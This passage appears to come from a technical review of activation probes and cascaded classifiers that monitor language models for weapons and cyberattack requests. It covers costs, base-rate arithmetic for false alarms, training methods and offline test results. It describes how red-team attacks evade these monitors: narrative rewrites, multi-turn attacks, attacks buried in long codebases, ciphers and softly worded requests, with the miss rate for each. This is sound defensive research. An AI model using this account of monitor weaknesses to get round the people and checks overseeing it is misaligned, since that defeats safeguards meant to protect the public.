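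The millionfold saving shrank to a factor of two or three in a cascade. One version matched a trained 8-billion-parameter classifier while running that classifier on 40% of conversations. The probe adds almost no compute, so the cascade used about 40% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every conversation, a 2.5-fold saving. Anthropic's later system saved much more because it escalated a far smaller share of conversations.

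The rule for choosing which conversations to escalate would also need to change before deployment. McKenzie and colleagues escalated those with scores closest to the median, which made sense because half of their test cases were high-stakes and the uncertain ones fell near the median. In live traffic almost everything is harmless, including the median conversation. The rule would therefore send routine requests to the expensive classifier and could skip the conversations with the highest scores.

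Later designs have superseded both experiments. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers concentrated on plain linear probes rather than retrained layers, used a threshold to decide what to escalate, and had people attack the finished system. Google's researchers developed a similar design for cyberattack prompts, in which a probe handled most cases and a language model judged about 8%.

### Costs outside the operation count

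Storing the activations needed to train a probe takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 108 megabytes for one layer of Gemma 3 27B and 6.7 gigabytes for all 62. This difference in size explains why two teams give opposite advice about storing activations. Kramár and colleagues read one layer and recommend saving the activations to disk, which makes it quick to try many probe designs. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer and found that moving so much data took longer than recomputing it. Long prompts make the problem worse, and raised training costs 22-fold for the Gemini probes.

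The costs are modest for a small research project. McKenzie and colleagues stored about 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. Saving activations from all 80 layers instead of one would have taken around 33 terabytes. Training a probe took at most two hours on one A100 data-centre chip. In total, they spent about $7,000 on computing, including failed experiments and the external classifiers.

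The software that serves the model must also make the activations available. This can be easy in research code. *The cognitive companion* (2026), a study of probes that detect when an AI agent's reasoning is going wrong, obtained them by switching on an option in the software that ran Gemma 4 E4B, and reports very little extra memory use. A commercial service may split a model's layers across many chips. Linear probes suit this arrangement because each chip can compute its layers' part of the weighted sum and pass on a single number. The connections still need thorough testing. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let attackers through even when the classifier worked.

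Some of these costs recur with every new model. Running 70,000 training prompts through it, at an assumed average of 1,000 tokens each, takes as much computing as reading 70 million tokens of customers' prompts, which is little for a large provider. Fitting the probe also takes little enough computing to repeat many times. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best result on validation data. Testing costs more: Anthropic offered outside attackers up to $35,000 for breaking its classifiers, and test results for an old probe may not apply to its replacement.

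A probe adds practically no delay, since its score is ready almost as soon as the activations are. Escalation can add a delay because the second model has to process the conversation before it can classify it. Meanwhile, the system must either hold back the answer or keep sending text that it may later block. Cunningham and colleagues noted in 2025 that only a small fraction of inputs would be delayed. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, that would be about one exchange in eighteen, and an average overhead of 1% doesn't measure how long those users wait.

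Human review costs far more than either automated stage. McKenzie and colleagues suggest it as a possible second stage but don't estimate its cost. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and a reviewer needs five minutes per case. Reviewing the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalates would take about 4,600 hours a day, or more than 570 people working eight-hour shifts. If an external classifier first reduced the cases to 0.05% of traffic, the share that Anthropic's cascade flagged, five or six people could review them.

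## How small error rates become many blocked requests

Most of the cases reaching those five or six reviewers would probably be harmless. Suppose 10 of a service's million daily exchanges are harmful, and the service blocks 0.05% of all exchanges, or 500 a day. Even if those 500 include all 10 harmful exchanges, the other 490 are blocked by mistake, so at most 2% of the blocks are correct. The share of a detector's flags that are correct is called its precision.

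The figure of ten is an assumption because nobody can count the harmful exchanges that every detector misses. The table repeats the calculation for two other rates. Its last column assumes that the detector catches all the harm.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Largest share of 500 blocks that can be right | False-positive rate at which half the blocks would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
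| 10 | 2% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.01% |

### Bayes' rule

The general formula for precision comes from Bayes' rule:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d is the share of harmful exchanges the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. In the first example p is 0.00001, d is 1 and f is 0.00049, which gives 2%.

Because p is so small, lowering f raises precision much more than raising d does. A detector with the same false-positive rate that caught only half the harm would have a precision of 1%. Cutting its false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 9%, even if it caught no more of the harm.

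Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then.

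Test results can hide the problem because harmful samples make up a far larger share of test sets than of live traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The paper's own detectors read records of an agent's actions, not activations, but the same arithmetic applies. One had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. On a test set that was half attacks, about 80% of its alerts would be correct. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. If ten sessions in a million were attacks, about one alert in 25,000 would be correct.

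Some researchers now report precision at an assumed rate of harm, but the rates they choose are still high for this purpose. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour, uses 8%. A detector that caught every harmful case and wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless ones would have a precision of 99.4% at that rate, but 2% if ten cases in a million were harmful.

A small test can't establish a very low false-positive rate either. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but this shows with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 0.4%. Showing that a rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-moderation service, accounts for this uncertainty by calculating precision from the pessimistic ends of its confidence intervals.

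### How developers weigh the two errors

Kramár and colleagues weight their error measure to account for how rare attacks are. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks, or 25 points of false alarms on hard negatives. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 harmless exchanges and ten points of missed attacks is one attack, so one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

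The researchers previously gave missed attacks one-fifth of this weight. Under that rule, the probe design they later selected flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attack prompts instead of 9%. They raised the weight because too many attacks were being missed. Even the lower false-alarm rate would mean about 2,100 wrong flags per million ordinary prompts, so a developer would have good reason to run a second check before refusing a flagged prompt.

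### What the second stage changes

A first stage can flag many exchanges because most of the users it flags never find out. At the 5.5% escalation rate measured on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sends 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage. The system flags 500 of those for blocking, so the second stage clears about 99% of what it receives. If the probe had made the final decision at the same threshold, it would have blocked one exchange in 18.

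The second stage also has an easier statistical task. If the probe escalates all ten harmful exchanges, they make up ten of the 55,000 exchanges the second stage receives, about 18 times their share of the original traffic. The second stage can wrongly flag 0.9% of the harmless exchanges it receives and still keep the overall block rate at 0.05%. However, these harmless exchanges are the ones that most resemble harmful ones, so a 0.9% error rate is harder to achieve on them than on ordinary traffic.

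The second opinion is not entirely independent either. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe contributes 55% of the final score and the external classifier 45%, so an exchange with a very high probe score gets through only if the classifier's score is very low. Kramár and colleagues' cascade skips the second opinion when the probe score is very low or very high, so a high enough score counts as an attack straight away.

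The price is that the second stage never sees harm the first one misses, so the share of harm caught is

share the first stage escalates × share of those cases the second stage flags

If the probe escalates eight of the ten harmful exchanges and the second stage flags 90% of those, the system catches 7.2 on average, and even a perfect second stage would catch only eight.

Monitors may be especially likely to miss harmful requests that are softly worded. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote harmful requests to make the harm more or less obvious without changing the intent. The model answered 344 of the requests only when they were softly worded. With thresholds set to a 1% false-positive rate, each monitor missed between 153 and 321 of these, or 44% to 93%. A first stage that escalates 5.5% of traffic has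 a looser threshold and would probably miss fewer, which is the main argument for letting it flag so much.

### Long agent runs

An AI agent working on a large programming task may go through hundreds of exchanges, and a single false alarm can interrupt the whole run. If each exchange has a chance r of being a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in n exchanges is

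1 − (1 − r)^n

If false alarms are independent and occur in 0.05% of exchanges, the chance of at least one is 1% over 20 exchanges, 9.5% over 200 and 39% over 1,000. To keep that chance at 1% over 200 exchanges, the developer would need a rate of about 0.005% per exchange.

In practice, flags tend to cluster, partly because people do different kinds of work. Suppose all the false alarms fall on the 1% of users who do security research. The average rate is still 0.05% per exchange, but theirs is 5%, so nearly every 200-exchange run of theirs would hit at least one. About 1% of all runs would be interrupted, instead of the 9.5% expected if false alarms were spread evenly, and the interruptions would always fall on the same users.

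Flags also cluster within a conversation, because the model processes earlier material again at each exchange and Anthropic's checks cover all of it. If an agent opens a file containing exploit code early in a run, that file may set off the check at every later step. In the extreme case, where every affected run is flagged at every exchange, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect only 0.05% of runs. A developer therefore has to count interrupted runs directly rather than calculate them from the rate per exchange.

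Compounding can also help catch attackers. If a monitor had an independent 30% chance of catching each exchange in an attack, it would catch a ten-exchange attack 97% of the time. In practice, a disguise that works once will probably work again, so the real figure would be lower.

### Tokens, exchanges, sessions and accounts

Published false-alarm rates use different units, so comparing them directly can be very misleading. The smallest unit is the token, and a monitor that scores responses can raise a false alarm at any token. If a 1,000-token response had a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and the tokens were independent, the rate per token would be about one in two million. But the scores of neighbouring tokens are closely related, especially after smoothing, so the developer has to measure the rate for whole exchanges separately.

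A session contains many exchanges, so the fallback rate per session is higher than the rate per exchange. The website Tech Jack Solutions reported in June 2026 that, by Anthropic's early figures, Fable 5's classifiers triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If a session consisted of 20 independent exchanges, 5% per session would be about 0.26% per exchange, which is roughly five times the 0.05% block rate on Sonnet 4.5, rather than a hundred times. Some difference is to be expected because the Fable classifiers covered more subjects.

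Errors that are rare per message become very likely over a year of regular use. Someone who sends 20 messages on each of 250 working days sends 5,000 a year. At an error rate of 0.05% per message, that person has a 92% chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. A rule that suspended accounts after a single flag would eventually suspend most regular customers, so a developer needs to look for patterns across an account's flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly argues for waiting before responding to an alarm, because acting on every signal is expensive when few users are attackers.

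### Whose requests the rate describes

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat is an average across all the topics people discussed there. If 0.5% of the conversations were about biology and all the refusals fell on them, the classifier would refuse 20% of biology conversations, and a biologist would find it nearly unusable.

The average may not hold for other traffic either. Three of Anthropic's systems with thresholds set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic. Those rates are reassuring for the typical user, but they don't measure the rate for any particular profession. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although all had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

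At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, 6.71% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and 11.48% of longer harmless conversations about security. If half of a security engineer's prompts were like the questions that resembled attacks and the rest were ordinary, the probe would flag about 3.7% of the engineer's prompts, about five times the rate for ordinary prompts alone.

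Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, Abbasi and colleagues found that 11.7% of alerts would be right if 2% of sessions were attacks and the rest were ordinary. If the rest were all hard negatives, the figure would fall to 3.9%.

The choice of harmless prompts used to set a monitor's threshold can also make the monitor look better at catching harm than it is. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a test of an activation probe whose threshold was set on plainly worded harmless prompts, of which it typically flagged about 1%. The probe caught 72% to 79% of the disguised harmful prompts that the model had answered, but the threshold did not limit false alarms on harmless prompts with similar disguises. Overall, the paper concludes that such monitors do no better than the model's own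 refusals at matched false-alarm rates.

Adjusting the threshold for each new group of users can still leave a detector that raises many false alarms or misses most attacks. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions from an unfamiliar field to adjust thresholds and restore the original alert rate. One detector still wrongly flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions. Another caught only 12% to 27% of attacks after the adjustment. A developer who raises the threshold until biologists stop complaining may likewise let through many of the biological attacks the monitor was meant to catch.

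### What a false alarm costs

A precision of 2% means 49 false alarms for every correct flag. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does after a flag and how much harm a correct flag prevents. Refusing 49 harmless questions may be worthwhile if it stops someone from building a biological weapon, but probably not if it stops one unconvincing phishing email.

Logging does not directly affect the user, so a developer can tolerate logging many harmless exchanges. The burden falls on the people who read the logs. Axelsson warned that they may stop paying attention even when there are few enough alarms to investigate.

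Falling back to a weaker model when a request is flagged makes a broad detector easier to tolerate, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that starting with a very broad biology classifier let the company give users access to the model while it kept working on the safeguards. But a false alarm at the 20th of 200 exchanges would also affect the remaining 180 unless the user switches back to the stronger model.

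Someone whose simple question is refused can rephrase it or look elsewhere, but an agent may stop halfway through a job, after changing some files but not others that depend on them. If the agent has to start again after each independent false alarm, a 200-exchange task with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange takes about 210 exchanges on average, or 5% more work. A 2,000-exchange task takes about 3,440, or 72% more. Saving progress would avoid most of this waste. But if a file the agent needs caused the false alarm, the agent would trigger it again after every restart and never finish the task.

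## Offline tests on weapons-related requests

Most of the public evidence on how well probes detect weapons requests comes from one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4. Cunningham and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran a probe over about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared it with two external classifiers. The probe stopped nearly as many attacks as the better classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because only Anthropic has access to Claude's activations.

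### How the test worked

The recorded attacks came from red-teamers, people Anthropic pays for getting past its safeguards. The researchers used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. This prevents a detector from scoring well just because it was trained on a particular person's tricks, although two people can come up with the same trick.

A language model graded each response against a checklist of details that a useful answer would contain, and further filters removed refusals. In Anthropic's red-teaming, a response counts as harmful if it contains at least half as many of the listed details as an answer from a model without safeguards.

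An attack was counted as failed if the detector flagged the exchange at any point while Claude was responding. A flag at the 900th token of a 1,000-token answer therefore made the attack a failure, even though the attacker might already have most of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring may understate attack success.

The two comparison classifiers were a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a fine-tuned internal model about a third its size. The researchers set every detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They cut exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover attacks buried in longer documents or codebases.

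### Training on labels for whole exchanges

The training exchanges were machine-written, following a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. An external classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 estimated the probability that each exchange was harmful, and the probe was trained to match these estimates. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the probe.

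When labels cover whole exchanges, a plainly trained probe gives harmless openings middling scores. Suppose exchanges A and B open with the same question about growing bacteria, but A then turns to weapons while B remains ordinary coursework. The model can't attend to later text, so its activations are identical until the exchanges diverge, and the probe must give both openings the same score. Because A is labelled "harmful" and B "harmless", training pushes that score towards the middle.

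The usual training penalty for a score p is −ln(p) when the label is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. For a token in the shared opening, the two penalties add up to

−ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

This total is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.39. At p = 0.02, a sensible score for an innocent question, it is 3.93. Plain training therefore pushes the probe towards 0.5 on text that contains nothing harmful.

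The first part of Cunningham and colleagues' two-part remedy is to average the pre-sigmoid scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.25, which the sigmoid turns into 0.22. Without averaging, the token that scored 10 would have given almost 1 on its own.

The second is the exponential weighting:

weight at position t = e^(z_t) ÷ (sum of e^z over all positions)

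Here z_t is the 16-token average ending at position t. An exchange's training penalty is the weighted average of the penalties at its positions. In the invented example below, each exchange has only four positions.

| Averaged scores and label | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| A: −4, −4, 4, 4 (harmful) | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| B: −4, −4, −4, −4 (harmless) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
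| B with a false alarm: −4, −4, −4, 4 (harmless) | 1.02 | 4.01 |

A developer would want the scores in the first row, which are low during the innocent opening and high once the exchange turns to weapons. Equal weighting penalises these scores heavily, almost entirely because they are low in the opening. Exponential weighting gives the opening about 0.03% of the total weight, so the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring it as harmless. It also makes the penalty for the false alarm in the last row about four times as large.

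Weighting by a score's absolute value would not solve the problem. A confident −4 in the opening would count as much as a 4 later, and the penalty for A would again be 2.02.

### Results for the probe alone

The all-layer probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, or roughly 100 of the 7,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, sampling error would put the rate between about 1.1% and 1.7%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because red-teamers tend to submit many variations of one attack.

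At this rate, the probe did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. As in the 2025 tests, the comparison may favour the probe, because the attackers were probably trying to evade other detectors.

Kramár and colleagues did not test an all-layer probe, so their work on cyberattack requests can't confirm that reading fewer layers lets more attacks through.

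A probe trained with neither the 16-token averaging nor the exponential weights let through the most attacks. Adding either one improved the probe, and using both gave the best result. Averaging over windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

The researchers also tried training on a running maximum, in which the score at each position is the highest score so far. This matches how the monitor works in use, where one high score is enough to stop a response. But training then corrects only the token that set the maximum, which can make learning difficult. To avoid this, they tried introducing the maximum gradually, but the exponential weights gave better results than either version.

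These comparisons used the same recorded attacks that produced the 1.4% figure. If the comparisons guided the final design, some of the probe's advantage may be luck that would not carry over to new attacks. This bias is probably small for choices with large, consistent effects, such as whether to average at all.

### Why combining detectors helped

Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the two external classifiers combined, which cost more to run. For each pair, the researchers took a weighted average of the pre-sigmoid scores:

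combined score = α × first score + (1 − α) × second score

They chose the α that let through the fewest attacks on the test set itself, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. The effect is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights were close to the best choice for them.

Averaging the two detectors' scores helps when they miss different attacks. Suppose a score above 0 counts as a detection, and an attack scores −1 on the classifier and 3 on the probe. The average is 1, so the combination catches it. If the attack scores −1 on both, the combination misses it.

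Cunningham and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how much the detectors differed in their rankings of the attacks. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical. The probe's correlation with the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers. For example, suppose one classifier ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A second classifier that ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, while a probe that ranks them 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 has a correlation of 0.5 with the first.

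The probe's low correlation with the classifier is useful because the probe is also accurate on its own. A detector that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero too, but it would be useless. The measurement covers only attacks, so it doesn't establish that the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on different harmless requests.

In 2025 experiments with bioweapons prompts, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its large second-stage classifier alone, even though it never averaged the two stages' scores. They attributed the improvement to the first stage screening out many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few harmful ones. They cautioned that the improvement might not hold against attackers who could reliably keep the first stage's score low.

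The 2026 offline cascade, which cut costs a hundredfold, used the probe's score alone when that score was low and averaged it with the second stage's score when it was high. The cascade also caught more attacks than the Haiku classifier running on every exchange.

### False alarms on harmless science

The probe's higher flag rate on harmless scientific requests weakens the claim that it nearly matches the Haiku classifier. If the researchers had set the thresholds so that both flagged the same share of these requests, rather than the same share of WildChat, the probe would have needed a higher threshold relative to the classifier's and would have missed more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the size of the difference in flag rates, so readers can't calculate how many more.

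A follow-up study on open models gives a better idea of how much the choice of harmless examples matters. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes with the same averaging and weighting on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The study is not an independent check, because several of the researchers, including Cunningham, work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported others. They were also proposing a replacement for the earlier training method, which gave them a reason to look for its weaknesses.

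The chemistry tests compared 895 attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming with several sets of harmless text. The measure, log-space AUROC, is roughly the average share of attacks caught as the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. The ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% count equally. Random guessing would score about 2%. Each cell below gives the score for Cunningham and colleagues' training method, then the score for the new method.

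| Harmless test set | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and college science exam questions | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 98% |
| Chemistry texts (ChemPile) | 95%, 94% | 92%, 91% | 90%, 88% |
| WildChat conversations not about chemistry | 84%, 88% | 80%, 87% | 89%, 89% |
| Chemistry reasoning problems (Ether0) | 78%, 78% | 66%, 67% | 66%, 72% |
| Very difficult science questions (GPQA) | 76%, 81% | 68%, 72% | 74%, 74% |
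| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 64%, 68% | 62%, 70% | 72%, 77% |

The attacks are the same in every row, so the differences come from the harmless text. With the earlier method, replacing general WildChat conversations with chemistry ones lowered the score by 16 to 20 percentage points. Exam questions caused almost no trouble, even though they also contain plenty of chemistry. A developer who tested a monitor only on exam questions could therefore badly underestimate how often it would flag real users' chemistry questions.

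These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 1.4% for Sonnet 4, because the open models are different and He and colleagues trained their chemistry probes on different data. The fall from general to chemical conversation is the more useful result, and it is consistent with what Cunningham and colleagues saw on Claude.

The biology results follow a similar pattern, although the harmful exchanges also changed between the two tests. On Llama, the new method scored 96% when the harmless exchanges came from general WildChat traffic and 68% on a collection of biology conversations, only some of which broke Anthropic's rules. He and colleagues also trained their own version of the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for cyberattack prompts. Its score fell from 93% to 20%, so developers may need to retest a design that works well for one kind of misuse before relying on it for another.

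### Do probes react to keywords?

He et al. attribute many of the false alarms to the exponential weights. In a harmful exchange, one very high-scoring passage receives nearly all the weight, so the probe can learn to match the training label by reacting to a single alarming term. The same term may then trigger a false alarm in a conversation between biologists. He et al. argue that a shortage of harmless examples can't fully explain the problem, because Cunningham et al. had already included many harmless scientific exchanges in training.

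The replacement method scores an exchange by averaging its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so one high-scoring window is no longer enough to give the exchange a high score. It also penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges to discourage isolated peaks.

This requirement doesn't ensure that the evidence is spread through the exchange, because all eight of the highest windows could come from the text around one keyword. The windows start one token apart, so neighbouring ones share 15 of their 16 tokens, and a single very high-scoring word raises the score of every window that contains it. Choosing windows that don't overlap would be a stricter test.

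The new method improved results slightly in chemistry and more in biology. In chemistry, its scores averaged over the harmless test sets were about 3 points higher than the earlier method's on Llama and Qwen and 2 points higher on Gemma, though the gain on Llama is no larger than the variation between training runs. In biology, the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by about 36% relative to the earlier method.

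In chemistry, changing which activations the probe read mattered more than changing how it was trained. Probes usually read the running vector that each layer updates. He and colleagues also tried reading only what each layer's feed-forward step added to that vector, which raised the chemistry scores by 7 to 12 points. In biology, reading the attention step's contribution worked best on Llama and Gemma, while reading the feed-forward step's contribution worked best on Qwen. The researchers don't establish why, and a developer would probably have to test the options for each model and subject.

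The language models themselves were also fine-tuned as classifiers. On Llama, the probe and the classifier both scored about 82% in biology. In chemistry, the probe did better, with a reported 76% against 66%, although its results on the individual test sets average 82%. The classifier made only one pass over its training data, while the chemistry probe made up to twenty, so training the classifier for longer might have narrowed the gap.

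One test separated wording from meaning by rewriting requests in five ciphers. When Llama couldn't read a cipher, the probes did little better than chance. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to understand the ciphers, the original probe detected the harmful requests without retraining, with an AUROC of up to 98.85%. It therefore can't have been relying on the spelling of forbidden words. But it could still have been reacting to the idea of a dangerous substance rather than to an intention to use it, the distinction that matters for legitimate science.

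He and colleagues report that the new method still does worse in professional conversations full of technical terms, especially long ones. A long technical discussion can produce steadily high scores, much like a conversation with a person planning an attack, and requiring more high-scoring passages does not help distinguish the two.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Independent tests of activation monitors on biology or chemistry are scarce. Kramár and colleagues used the open Gemma 2 9B model to test their designs on subjects other than cyberattacks, but these were truthfulness, ethical judgements, news topics and whether a text was a short description. Attention probes did very well on these tasks, where the training and test examples came from the same source, but the results are not direct evidence of how well monitors detect weapons requests.

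*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) examines activations on biosecurity prompts to study which kinds of prompt activate or bypass a model's refusal mechanism. A model can refuse a harmless question or answer a dangerous one, so measuring refusal is different from measuring how well a monitor detects misuse.

The closest independent evidence concerns harmful requests in general. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts, with alarming words in both the harmful and the harmless ones. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. On held-out prompts of this kind, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of text-only classifiers that learned a weight for each word or sequence of characters, so the probes were using more than vocabulary.

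The probes' advantage over the text-only classifiers was less consistent on prompts from other sources, ranging from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 prompts that sounded harmful but that the test's creators had judged safe. Anthropic's probe was trained on far more data, including harmless science, so it should do better. Still, the result supports He and colleagues' concern about keywords, and it comes from a researcher with no connection to a developer. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe only with other language models, so their results don't show how much of its performance a simple word-counting program could match.

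Tsatsos's main result is that, in four model families, a probe trained on a base model kept nearly all of its accuracy on two models built from it, one tuned to follow instructions and the other trained on a stronger model's reasoning. On the original test prompts, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A developer might therefore be able to reuse a probe after training the model further, but would still need to check the threshold on harmless scientific traffic before using the probe to block anything.

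## Offline tests on cyberattack requests

The most detailed public evidence on cyberattack requests comes from Google, where Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, and tested them on nine sets of prompts. By the study's own measure, the probe they selected did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked to judge the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe missed a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks hidden in a narrative. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, describes cyberattack requests as a harder area than the weapons requests that Anthropic studied.

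### Training data and test sets

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attack conversations. The study's data overview also lists harmless security questions as training material, but the detailed breakdown doesn't include them, so it is unclear how many the probe was trained on.

Unlike Anthropic's linear probes, most of Google's probes start by passing each token's activations through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. The selected probe then applies ten sets of scoring and attention weights to the network's output.

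Four of the test sets contain harmless prompts:

- Short ordinary prompts, all of them coding requests.
- Long ordinary prompts, made by surrounding a coding request with whole software repositories until it averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
- Short security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software.
- Machine-written security conversations that seem to be building towards an attack but never get there.

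The other five sets contain attacks. Security experts labelled the short attacks. For the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or between repositories. The multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become openly malicious. The fourth set applies published jailbreaks, such as adding a string of characters to the prompt, to the short attacks. In the last set, which the study calls adaptive red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a narrative. Rewriting can make a request harmless by accident, so a second model checked that the answer to the rewritten request was at least as harmful as the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original.

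The researchers chose each probe's threshold using only short attacks and short ordinary prompts unrelated to coding. The results on every other kind of test prompt therefore show how well a threshold set on simple cases works on different ones. Any deployed monitor will also have to handle prompts unlike those used to set its threshold.

### Why long inputs defeat averaging

A short attack barely changes the average score of a very long prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 200 tokens of attack and 900,000 tokens of harmless code. The probe gives each attack token a pre-sigmoid score of 3 and each harmless token −2, and it flags the prompt if the average is above 0. The average is −1.999, almost the same as for the code alone, so the probe misses the attack. In the tests, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% of attacks in long ones.

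Attention weighting helps less as more harmless text surrounds the attack. If each attack token counts 150 times as much as a harmless one, an attack among 1,000 harmless tokens receives 97% of the total weight, and the prompt scores 2.84. The same attack among 900,000 harmless tokens receives about 3%, and the prompt scores −1.84. In the tests, the attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

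The same probe flagged none of the long ordinary prompts, which doesn't fit Kramár and colleagues' objection that attention weighting raises too many false alarms on long inputs.

The selected probe instead computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

window score = sum of (weight × score) over ten tokens ÷ sum of the ten weights

prompt score = highest window score

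In the example, any window entirely inside the attack scores 3, no matter how much code surrounds it. The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

Taking the maximum score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more tokens that could score above the threshold. If one harmless token in a million did so, independently of the others, this rule would flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. A developer who set the threshold on short prompts would not see this increase.

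One version of MultiMax, with twenty sets of scoring weights, missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of long ordinary prompts. MultiMax adds together its highest scores, which can come from different places in the text, so twenty unrelated lines in a codebase can produce a high total even if no single passage resembles an attack.

Averaging scores over ten-token windows reduces the effect of stray tokens. If one token scores 3, its nine neighbours score −2 and all ten have equal weight, the window scores −1.5. This helps much less if the stray token gets most of the attention. If it had 150 times the weight of each neighbour, the window would score 2.7. The selected probe flagged 1.23% of long ordinary prompts and 0.7% of short ones.

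The alternative is to train on long prompts. When the researchers did this with an attention probe, its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, and its overall result was slightly better than the selected probe's. But the training cost rose 22-fold because the activations for so many long prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory. Since training on short prompts costs so little, a developer might well pay the higher cost once for a final probe, but it would be much harder to justify for each of the thousands of designs in an automated search.

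### The selected probe against Gemini 2.5 Flash

The language model in this comparison received a fixed instruction and each prompt, and answered whether the prompt was an attack.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
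| Multi-turn security conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| *Weighted error* | 2.64% | 2.04% |

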